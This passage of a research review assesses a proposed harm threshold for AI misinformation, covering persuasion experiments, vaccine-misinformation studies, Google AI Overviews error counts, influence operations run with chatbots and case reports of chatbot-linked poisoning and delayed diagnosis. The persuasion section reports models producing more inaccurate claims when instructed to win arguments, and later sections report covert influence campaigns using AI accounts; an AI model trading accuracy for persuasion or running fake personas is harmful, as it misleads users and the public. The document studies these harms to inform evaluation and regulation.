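*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. In the treatment groups, a model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from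 the same model.

Most of the models were not told to lie, but they still made false claims, and they made more when they were most persuasive. The most persuasive strategy was to supply many facts and pieces of evidence. When the researchers asked for this, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points. The models made about 22 claims per conversation in those conditions, of which 30% (between six and seven) were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

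The fall in accuracy from 78% to 62% may be the most important result for a competence score, because only the instructions had changed. Even if a developer tested a model's factual accuracy honestly, a customer could then lower it by telling the model to win arguments with facts.

It is less clear that the false claims caused the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found one model no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when told to use facts. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal a difference. The experiments as a whole provide better evidence. Across them, inaccurate claims were not positively associated with persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not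 it is true.

The Berkeley threshold covers these results only in part, because the falsehoods were mostly unintended but the persuasion was deliberate. The experiment measured opinions about policies, not belief in any particular false claim, so an evaluator can't use it to estimate the probability that someone will believe an error. It is also unclear how many people would argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes, the average length of these conversations, without being paid.

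### Vaccine misinformation

*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment directly relevant to the Berkeley proposal's vaccine example. In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public, people in the UK and the US were randomly assigned to see either false or factual information about the vaccines. Compared with the factual information, the false information reduced the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, with uncertainty ranges of about 4 to 9 points. Misinformation that sounded scientific was associated with larger falls, which matters because chatbots can easily produce that style.

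Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, point out two weaknesses in the earlier design. The decision was hypothetical, and the researchers asked after each of five false items whether it had made the participant less inclined to get vaccinated, which may have influenced the answers. In June 2021, de Saint Laurent and colleagues showed 1,269 unvaccinated people either neutral news only or neutral news plus one invented headline for or against the vaccines. The headlines had no significant effect on their intentions. In a later experiment, repeating a false anti-vaccine headline made people believe it more but did not substantially change what they planned to do.

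*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) found the same split between beliefs and intentions among 10,600 people. Misinformation lowered the accuracy of their beliefs by 0.09 on a four-point scale, and corrections raised it by 0.16, but neither had a detectable effect on intentions. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small.

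The results may conflict less than they seem to. Five false posts are more exposure than one headline, and people still unvaccinated by June 2021 had already had months to decide. A chatbot giving early advice about a new disease would be closer to Loomba and colleagues' conditions than to the later ones. With about 420 people in each group, the 2021 experiment could also easily have missed an effect on one person in 100. If a million people saw the same claim, an effect of that size would change 10,000 decisions.

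Even so, the example supports the threshold less well than Raman and colleagues imply. The harm depends on false beliefs leading people to refuse vaccination, and later experiments did not find that effect. Those experiments also measured intentions and did not count vaccinations or illnesses.

### From an experiment to a risk estimate

A good experiment can measure how many extra bad decisions a wrong answer causes. Suppose researchers give 400 parents an invented scenario with an AI answer that states a dangerously wrong dose, and give another 400 the scenario alone. If 8% of the first group and 3% of the second choose a dangerous dose, the answer adds five percentage points. With groups of this size, the true difference could be about 2 to 8 points. A product that gives 1,000 such answers a week would then cause roughly 20 to 80 extra bad decisions each week.

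Researchers have to plant the error, because 800 parents who each asked an assistant one question would probably never see a dangerous answer if only one in 10,000 was dangerous. Planting dangerous advice in the care of real patients would be unethical, so experimenters use invented patients or safer topics. Spearing and colleagues chose economics partly to avoid exposing people to health misinformation. Bean and colleagues' participants read about symptoms they did not have, without the fear and urgency of a real emergency. A frightened parent might check an answer more carefully or follow it at once, and a written scenario can't show which.

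Choosing a dangerous dose is also different from giving it to a child, and many children who receive one will recover, so the chance of severe injury after a given overdose has to be estimated from medical records. Few of these experiments follow participants for as long as the one month in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and that follow-up tracked opinions rather than behaviour.

*False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK government, reports clear cases of individual harm, including preventable deaths from false health claims. It contrasts these with broader evidence that people are generally hard to persuade of things that conflict with their existing beliefs. A parent who asks a chatbot about a dose may have no existing belief that would make them doubt a false answer, so research on vaccines and politics could understate the danger of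 ordinary factual errors.

Participants in these experiments also usually decide alone, and the experiment ends when they answer. Outside the laboratory, a parent told the wrong dose might ask a sister who notices the mistake, or might pass the dose on to other parents. To estimate the harm across a population, an evaluator needs records of how many people received the answer and what they did with it.

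## Deployed systems: errors, reach, onward spread and recorded harm

Google places AI Overviews, short summaries generated by its Gemini models, above the ordinary links on many search pages. At the request of the New York Times, an AI startup called Oumi tested their accuracy in October 2025 and again in February 2026, with 4,326 searches each time. The newspaper's article, reprinted in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

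### From an error rate to a count

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. If every search produced an Overview and 9% of them were wrong, people would receive 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour. That fits the article's "tens of millions". But many searches produce no Overview, and the article doesn't give the share that do. *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) assumed that half of searches produce one, which cuts the total to 225 billion a year.

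| Share of searches with an Overview | Wrong answers per year | Per day | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 billion | 1.23 billion | 51 million |
| 50% | 225 billion | 616 million | 26 million |
| 20% | 90 billion | 247 million | 10 million |

Published totals also differ because journalists round them loosely. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* first gives millions of wrong answers a day, then tens of millions an hour. Both can be true, but even ten million an hour is 240 million a day. All these totals come from the same February test, so they don't corroborate one another.

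### Benchmark questions and ordinary searches

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions that OpenAI built. Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google".

With 4,326 questions, chance alone would shift a 9% error rate by only about one percentage point either way. Mistakes in the marking could matter more. If the answer key, or the AI system Oumi used to check the answers, wrongly rejected 3% of the correct Overviews but caught every real error, the true error rate would be about 6%. Almost a third of the counted errors would be correct answers marked wrong.

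The choice of questions is a bigger problem. OpenAI picked many of the SimpleQA questions because its earlier models had answered them wrongly, and each has one short answer, such as a date. Ordinary searches include those for football scores, opening hours and particular websites, and many of these are easier. The 9% figure may therefore be too high for searches as a whole.

It could still be too low for the questions that matter most. A parent who asks about a baby's fever may need several facts, a correction and a warning, none of which SimpleQA tests. An Overview can also answer the question correctly and make a mistake elsewhere. In an example from Search Engine Land, Google correctly gave the baseball player Dick Drago's age at death but got the date wrong.

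In Google's tests, Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google says Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results. A product can therefore be much better than its underlying model. However, the medical products that Wu and colleagues tested by hand did worse than the automatic tests had suggested.

Oumi's test also doesn't report what share of errors are severe. One error it found was an Overview that said Bob Marley's museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. If one in a million of the errors in Chandler's total were dangerous, Google would give about 600 dangerous answers a day. If one in 10,000 were, it would give about 60,000.

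### Whether users can catch the errors

Oumi also found that the linked websites did not fully support 37% of the accurate answers in October and 56% in February. Google's answers became more accurate over this period, but combining these figures with the accuracy rates shows that the share of all answers that were both accurate and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

Few users try to check the sources. Chandler cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study, which found that people who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in only 1%. People who saw no summary clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. These figures don't show that the summaries misled anyone, since a person with a good answer has no need to click. But a company that assumes its users check the sources would need much better evidence.

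Sometimes the rest of the search page exposes the error. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the AI Overview was that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, but a newspaper headline about it appeared directly below. Users of a chatbot that shows no other search results can't notice errors this way.

### Users and reach

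User numbers are the obvious measure of reach because companies publish them and some laws attach duties to them. In November 2026, Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report of his remarks by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, puts the increase at 200 million in two months. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported Alphabet's announcement that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. Google's AI Overviews already had 2 billion monthly users in July 2025.

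Adding these numbers together would count many people more than once, because they use more than one of the products. The numbers also can't reliably rank the products, because someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most weekly totals.

The number of users is also only an upper limit on how many people receive a particular false answer. Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 120,000 people, asks about a medicine dose for an infant. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong and the errors are unrelated, about 12 of them receive a dangerous answer. With the same number of users, a faulty update that gives everyone who asks the same wrong dose would reach all 120,000.

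Changes in the number of users can still help estimate changes in harm. A rise from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users increases expected harm by a fifth if the new users ask similar questions and are just as likely to follow the answers. A company could therefore meet a limit on total harm in summer and exceed it by autumn without changing its model.

### How errors travel beyond the first user

People who pass on an AI system's answer usually believe it. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the British communications regulator Ofcom, argues that this makes disinformation and misinformation inseparable.

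An AI system can turn disinformation into misinformation. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship for technology journalists and ranked himself first. A day later, Google named him first among the journalists known for competitive eating. Anyone who passed that on would have been repeating Germain's invention without knowing it. Google responded that most such examples involve searches people wouldn't really make, and that its protections block the overwhelming majority of spam.

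Published fact-checks do not always stop chatbots from repeating false claims. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity had published articles about the claims. A person who asks a chatbot to check a doubtful post could therefore come away more confident in the falsehood.

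The onward-spread multiplier depends on how many others each person tells, which a chatbot company can't see in its own records. Propaganda researchers have a similar problem, because they rarely know how many people a campaign has persuaded. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes instead tracking how far the content moves between communities, platforms and media. Raman and colleagues mention its six-category scale as a possible measure of spread.

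| Category | How far the content has travelled | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further | A pro-Chinese spam network whose only apparent audience was its own accounts |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported it |
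| Four | Mainstream media | A fake website's story about Qatar and the World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians who repeat it | A false claim about 5G phone networks and COVID-19 that the actor Woody Harrelson shared |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | Theories about 5G that led British arsonists to attack phone masts |

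The scale lets investigators compare campaigns quickly using observable evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that promoted a supposed expert institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) places the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Its social media posts typically got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated another campaign, which it called "Tech and Tariffs", Category One.

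OpenAI's investigators have also found that a post's text may explain little of its spread. Their report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of AI-generated posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The investigators think the popularity of the accounts that posted them was probably a main cause. If so, to predict how far a false claim will travel, an evaluator needs to know who is likely to repeat it, as well as testing the model's outputs.

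### Does the Breakout Scale suit private answers?

Nimmo designed the scale mainly for covert campaigns, but he also intended it for misinformation spread in good faith, including false claims about the coronavirus. The scale suits a chatbot's mistake once somebody has posted it online, since investigators could then follow it from a parents' forum, for example, to other platforms and newspapers.

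The scale works badly for an answer that stays in private chats. If ten thousand parents are told the same wrong dose and none repeats it, the error belongs in Category One with the failed Polish campaign. A harmless rumour that a famous singer repeats would be in Category Five. The scale barely accounts for severity below its top level.

Even the top level, Category Six, is a poor guide to harm. In 2016, Russian operatives organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts the operation in Category Six, because investigators who had discovered it beforehand would have needed to act urgently. That reasoning makes sense for deciding when to raise an alarm, but not for estimating damage. The category also includes "some other form of concrete action", which, read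 literally, would cover one parent giving a child the wrong dose.

The levels also can't be used in the product rule, because they are only ranks. A Category Four claim need not reach twice as many people as a Category Two claim.

Researchers who study influence operations face a related problem. In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a business had used its model Claude to run fake social media personas for political clients. The business tried to build relationships through the personas instead of producing viral posts, and Anthropic suggested that such operations needed new measures. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a framework that considers individual conversations between people and AI systems and the information the models contain. The framework is designed for covert operations, but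 counting conversations is a better starting point for measuring private errors than counting platforms.

An evaluator could ask the developer how many people received substantially the same false claim, and how quickly that number grew. Only the developer has the records to answer this, and searching them would raise privacy problems. The evaluator could then use the Breakout Scale to warn that a claim has spread beyond private chats and that correcting the model will no longer be enough.

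### Multiplying persuasion by exposure

A study of vaccine content on Facebook comes much closer to the calculation that the Berkeley proposal needs. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published it in *Science* in 2024, and MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains the method. The researchers reasoned that content changes behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it persuades those who do, so they measured reach and persuasiveness separately and multiplied them.

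The researchers measured persuasion through randomized experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. Another group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damaged people's health. The researchers used this measure, further ratings and language-analysis software to predict the effect of each of 13,206 links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They then multiplied each prediction by the number of people who had viewed the link.

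The results in *Study*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, allow a rough check of the arithmetic. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or about 0.037 views for each of Facebook's 233 million American users. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 gives about 0.056 percentage points per user, close to the researchers' figure of 0.05.

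Vaccine-sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as flagged content did. It was less persuasive per view, but far more people saw it. The most-viewed link, a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who saw the headline probably never opened it.

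An evaluator who counted only false statements would have missed nearly all of this estimated effect. Such an evaluator could also miss a misleading chatbot answer about vaccine safety that accurately described the doctor's death but didn't mention how many vaccinated people had stayed well or that investigators had not established the cause. A competence score should count these omissions as errors, like those in NOHARM.

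A threshold that covers true but misleading content could lead a model to withhold facts that people need. Journalists and patients, for example, need to be able to discuss a suspicious death before anyone knows its cause. The Online Information Advisory Committee warns that overreaction to false information may threaten free expression more than the false information does. A rule that penalised only the missing context would still let the chatbot report the death.

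The size of the effect is also less certain than the 46-fold ratio suggests. The study measured intentions, and most later experiments found that misinformation had little effect on them. A drop of 2.28 points across 233 million users would mean about 5.3 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated. The researchers' exploratory estimate of the fall in actual vaccinations was lower, at up to 3 million, and Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes it as a "back-of-the-envelope estimate". A simple product also gives a person's tenth sceptical headline the same effect as the first. If each repetition has less effect, the product overstates the effect of the most widely seen material.

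*Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) tries to link exposure to what people did. The researchers note that the Facebook estimate extrapolates from experiments with headlines. They located anti-vaccine tweets by US county and combined them with each county's vaccination and infection records. Their model divides the population into groups, such as people willing to be vaccinated and people who are hesitant, and estimates how quickly exposure moves people between them. Because it also simulates the epidemic, it can track harm to people who never saw a tweet, as the Berkeley vaccine example requires. However, counties with more anti-vaccine tweets may differ in many other ways, so the model could attribute hesitancy to the tweets when it had another cause.

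For a chatbot, the Facebook method needs one more factor, which is the harm from each changed decision:

people who receive the claim × extra bad decisions per person × average harm per bad decision

Suppose a blatantly wrong dose reaches 1,000 parents and leads 5% of them to make a dangerous decision, while a subtly misleading answer reaches a million parents and leads 0.2% of them to make a bad one. The blatant error causes 50 bad decisions and the subtle one causes 2,000. The subtle answer therefore does more damage unless each bad decision caused by the blatant error is at least 40 times as harmful. Allen and her co-authors could leave out the harm per bad decision because every headline in their study affected the same decision.

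The method also depends on data only the company has. Facebook supplied the number of people who had viewed each link, and AI companies would have to supply similar counts for groups of equivalent answers.

### How much AI misinformation could do serious harm?

*What's the harm?* (Full Fact, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of what the charity checks is false content made with AI. That share reflects the charity's workload, which depends on what its staff choose to investigate, and it includes harmless fakes. In October 2026, the charity and the University of Westminster published a study that tried to separate harmless fakes from dangerous ones.

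Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 items, including AI-generated videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. People across the UK saw them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers assessed each item with a model of harm from an earlier four-year project at Westminster. They first asked whether the item created a substantively false or misleading understanding. They found that 94 did, while the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate.

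They then asked whether each item could cause or contribute to specific consequences, or might already have done so. They found substantive potential for this in 46 items (41%) and little or none in the other 66 (59%). The possible consequences fell into eight fields, including violent unrest, financial scams, damage to health and long-term changes in political attitudes.

The split supports a rule that puts severity first. At least 48 of the 94 misleading items had little or no potential for harm, and an evaluator who treated all 94 as equally important would give those items as much weight as the more harmful ones. But the Westminster model also counts harm from repeated exposure to similar claims, so some of the other 46 items might not meet the Berkeley requirement of "immediate severe harms". Of the 58 possible outcomes that the researchers classified by who was affected, 39 could affect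 a large part of society or all of it. Effects that wide are often gradual changes in attitudes, which are especially hard to trace to a single item.

The 41% applies only to the examples the researchers collected, which they describe as a snapshot, and is not an estimate of how much AI misinformation is dangerous. Examples that attract fact-checkers are probably more visible and more worrying than average, and fact-checkers rarely see private chatbot answers. The sample also mixes deliberate fakes with honest errors, although only the honest errors fall under the Berkeley threshold. The researchers judged the potential for harm and did not count people who had been harmed.

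### Recorded injuries

Doctors have described patients who were harmed, or nearly harmed, after following a chatbot's advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. He went to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks while doctors treated him for bromide poisoning.

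The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the man may have read something true about cleaning and applied it to food. The dangerous error could have been an omission, as were most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

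In another case, a patient developed double vision after a heart procedure and asked ChatGPT about it. Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, report that he relied on its mistaken assessment and put off treatment. He had had a transient ischemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can warn of a major stroke. The doctors considered the delay potentially life-threatening.

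These cases show that a chatbot's poor answer can lead to a medical emergency, which tests of models and experiments with invented patients can't show. They don't establish how often this happens, because doctors publish unusual cases and learn about a chatbot's role only if the patient mentions it. If one in ten million of ChatGPT's weekly users came to serious harm, that would be 120 people every week, and medical journals might describe one or two of them a year. Journals also publish few reports of people who went to hospital in time because a chatbot told them to, so the cases can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

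Even in a single case, the cause can be uncertain. The man with bromide poisoning might have found the same idea on a website. The patient with double vision might have waited anyway, as many people with passing symptoms do.

Incident databases collect more cases, but single entries can represent very different kinds and amounts of harm. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which gathers news reports, records the whole Oumi analysis as one incident, titled *Google AI Overviews Spread Millions of Misinformation Answers Daily*. The AI-generated explanation for this classification treats the spread of false information as a harm in itself, and the entry names no injured person. A database that counted the bromide poisoning in the same way would give one man's three weeks in hospital the same weight as hundreds of millions of wrong answers. The number of entries also rises when journalists become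 more interested in AI, even if the products have become safer.

Hospitals and poison centres could collect better evidence by asking about chatbot use in every case. Suppose researchers interviewed 500 parents who had given a child a dangerous dose of medicine and 500 similar parents who had given a safe one, and found that 100 of the first group and 60 of the second had consulted a chatbot. The odds of having consulted one would be about 1.8 times as high among the parents who gave a dangerous dose. That wouldn't prove that chatbots caused the errors, since parents who can't reach a pharmacist may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to get the dose wrong. But the comparison would include parents whom a chatbot had helped, and repeating it each year would show whether the risk was rising.

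## Expert and public judgements of how much risk is too much

Until hospitals collect such records, the probability of serious harm from AI misinformation across a whole society has to come from expert estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025.

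The study covered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and 71 claimed expertise in false or misleading information. For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which both make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

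False information came fifth under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
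| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

The severity scores are so close that their order means little. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. False information was not among them, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, so its figure must have fallen to between 5% and 10%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of the mitigations brief, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies.

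False information was also outside the top five when all 272 experts, whatever their field, chose up to three risks that worried them most. Deliberate disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) were both in the top five. Specialists in false information may see dangers that others miss, or they may worry more than the evidence warrants. Experts who feared falsehood in general may also have chosen one of these two related categories instead.

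### What counts as catastrophic

The panel's severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, three of which matter most here.

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
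| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced a standard framework for classifying harms from AI, and this scale is based on it. Hoffmann and Frase worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, which left severity and spread to future versions of the framework. Saeri and colleagues also drew on a 2024 severity scale by Simon Mylius of MIT.

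The scale's labels don't match ordinary usage or the Berkeley proposal's. A wrong dose that killed one child would be "substantial" on this scale, because "severe" starts at about 100 deaths. The bromide poisoning that put a man in hospital for three weeks would be "minor". An evaluator using the scale would conclude that a few hospital stays are not severe, and most doctors would disagree. A misinformation threshold for single products needs a scale with much finer steps at the low end.

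Putting deaths and money on the same level also implies an exchange rate between them. Level 4 starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. Level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. This tenfold drop arose because the researchers needed round numbers for very different harms, not because they decided a life was worth less in a larger disaster. They acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

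The financial column also has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion does not fall into any level. In pilot tests, experts objected that $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophe because some risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of level 4 at $10 billion.

These details affect the 12.8% because MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several types of harm. An expert could therefore predict a catastrophe in which nobody died. The financial limit is also lower than it looks, because $100 billion in worldwide harm over five years is only $20 billion a year.

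One panellist argued this way, saying that global losses from scams were already well above $20 billion a year and that no amount of spending on prevention was likely to keep the harm from false information below $100 billion over five years. But scammers deceive people on purpose, whereas the study defined this risk as AI systems "inadvertently" producing or spreading falsehoods and had a separate category for fraud. The panellist also seems to have counted all losses from scams, when only the increase caused by AI is relevant. Another panellist disagreed, arguing that people already believe so much misinformation from television and other sources that AI can add only limited harm.

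If several of the 71 experts included scams and propaganda, the 12.8% overstates the risk that the Berkeley threshold covers. Either way, the figure refers to all AI systems together, so it does not measure the risk from any single product. By contrast, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a related scale to individual incidents, so it leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events. For example, a million slightly misleading answers about vaccines might never appear as a serious incident.

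### Is a 10% chance intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks, citing guidelines from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, and the US Army Corps of Engineers. In a footnote, however, they describe 10% as a reference level for comparing the 24 risks, "not an objective threshold", and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

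The two statements are compatible. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. The most lenient limit that Koessler and colleagues found for an accident that kills 1,000 people is one in a million a year. The panel's reference level is about 20,000 times higher, for a disaster with at least a thousand times as many deaths. A 5% chance over five years would also far exceed that limit. Pragmatic mitigations therefore don't make the risk from false information tolerable just by bringing it below 10%.

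However, the comparison works only for deaths, because societies accept financial losses on a scale that they would never accept in lives. The panel's figure does not show which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind. If most were thinking of $100 billion in losses, limits for fatal accidents are the wrong standard.

### Why the estimates are not frequencies

Aviation regulators can count crashes, but the researchers say the Delphi percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Calibration requires many predictions with known outcomes, and the Delphi percentages concern a single year, 2030.

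The interval of 8.9% to 18.1% indicates how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It does not account for the possibility that the whole field is too pessimistic or too optimistic, so it can make the average seem more reliable than it is.

The average could also hide a sharp division. If 60 of the 71 experts gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 11 gave 55%, the mean would be just under 13%, although nobody gave a figure near that. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, so some division of this kind is likely.

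The figure may be too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and each expert rated the risks they had chosen to study. The researchers also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do. They describe the panel's estimates as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that range is wide enough to include a forecast of 1.3% alongside the panel's 12.8%.

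*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. The panel in the Delphi study, which Noetel also helped to run, gave a higher chance of catastrophe from false information alone within five years. The two groups may have had very different catastrophes in mind, which is a good reason to quote each number with its definition.

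The panel was not fully independent of the Berkeley proposal either. Raman, Madkour and Newman, who co-wrote the proposal, are also among the Delphi study's many co-authors, most of whom appear to have joined it as panellists. The panel had 272 experts, so these three can't have moved the averages much. But the study shouldn't count as separate confirmation from a group unfamiliar with the idea.

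The exercise still has value. The written reasons revealed the confusion about scams, which a percentage alone would have hidden. The Delphi method also gave experts who had misread a question two chances to correct their answers. Where there is no record of past disasters and experts aren't asked openly, a company's own staff usually make the same guesses in private.

### Experts on thresholds and halting

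Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce AI risks, including intolerable-risk thresholds. Their description of this measure assumed that a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, would set the thresholds, and that companies would be prepared to halt development and deployment immediately if one was breached. They did not ask the experts who should set the thresholds.

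Between 51% and 78% of the experts agreed that such thresholds would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. Misinformation was not one of the four kinds, and the closest was harm to democratic processes. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them, which rules out most of the ways a threshold could fail.

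In the survey, 97% of experts considered thresholds technically feasible, in that only 3% ticked "not feasible". Uuk and colleagues reserved that option for measures whose science or technology was not mature enough, so experts had no reason to tick it if they only doubted that a company would really stop selling its best product. Several experts expressed this doubt in written comments, citing competitive pressure. Some also found thresholds hard to define for abstract risks such as bias and effects on democracy. The 97% is therefore weak support for a misinformation threshold, which has the same problem of definition.

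Only a quarter of the 303 people invited completed the survey. Industry staff made up 17% of those invited but 8% of the respondents, so the people who would have to carry out a halt were the least well represented.

There is better evidence that experts want outsiders involved. Before the main survey, 15 people at a conference on AI safety rated 37 measures, and intolerable-risk thresholds came first. One of them added the condition "Effective if identified by legitimate 3rd parties". The Delphi panel gave governments, regulators and standards bodies a high degree of responsibility for nearly all the risks, alongside the developers of general-purpose models. It rated users and the affected public as the most vulnerable. However, neither group of experts voted on who has the right to decide how much risk other people should bear, which is a separate question from who is responsible for reducing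 it.

### How many errors the public accepts

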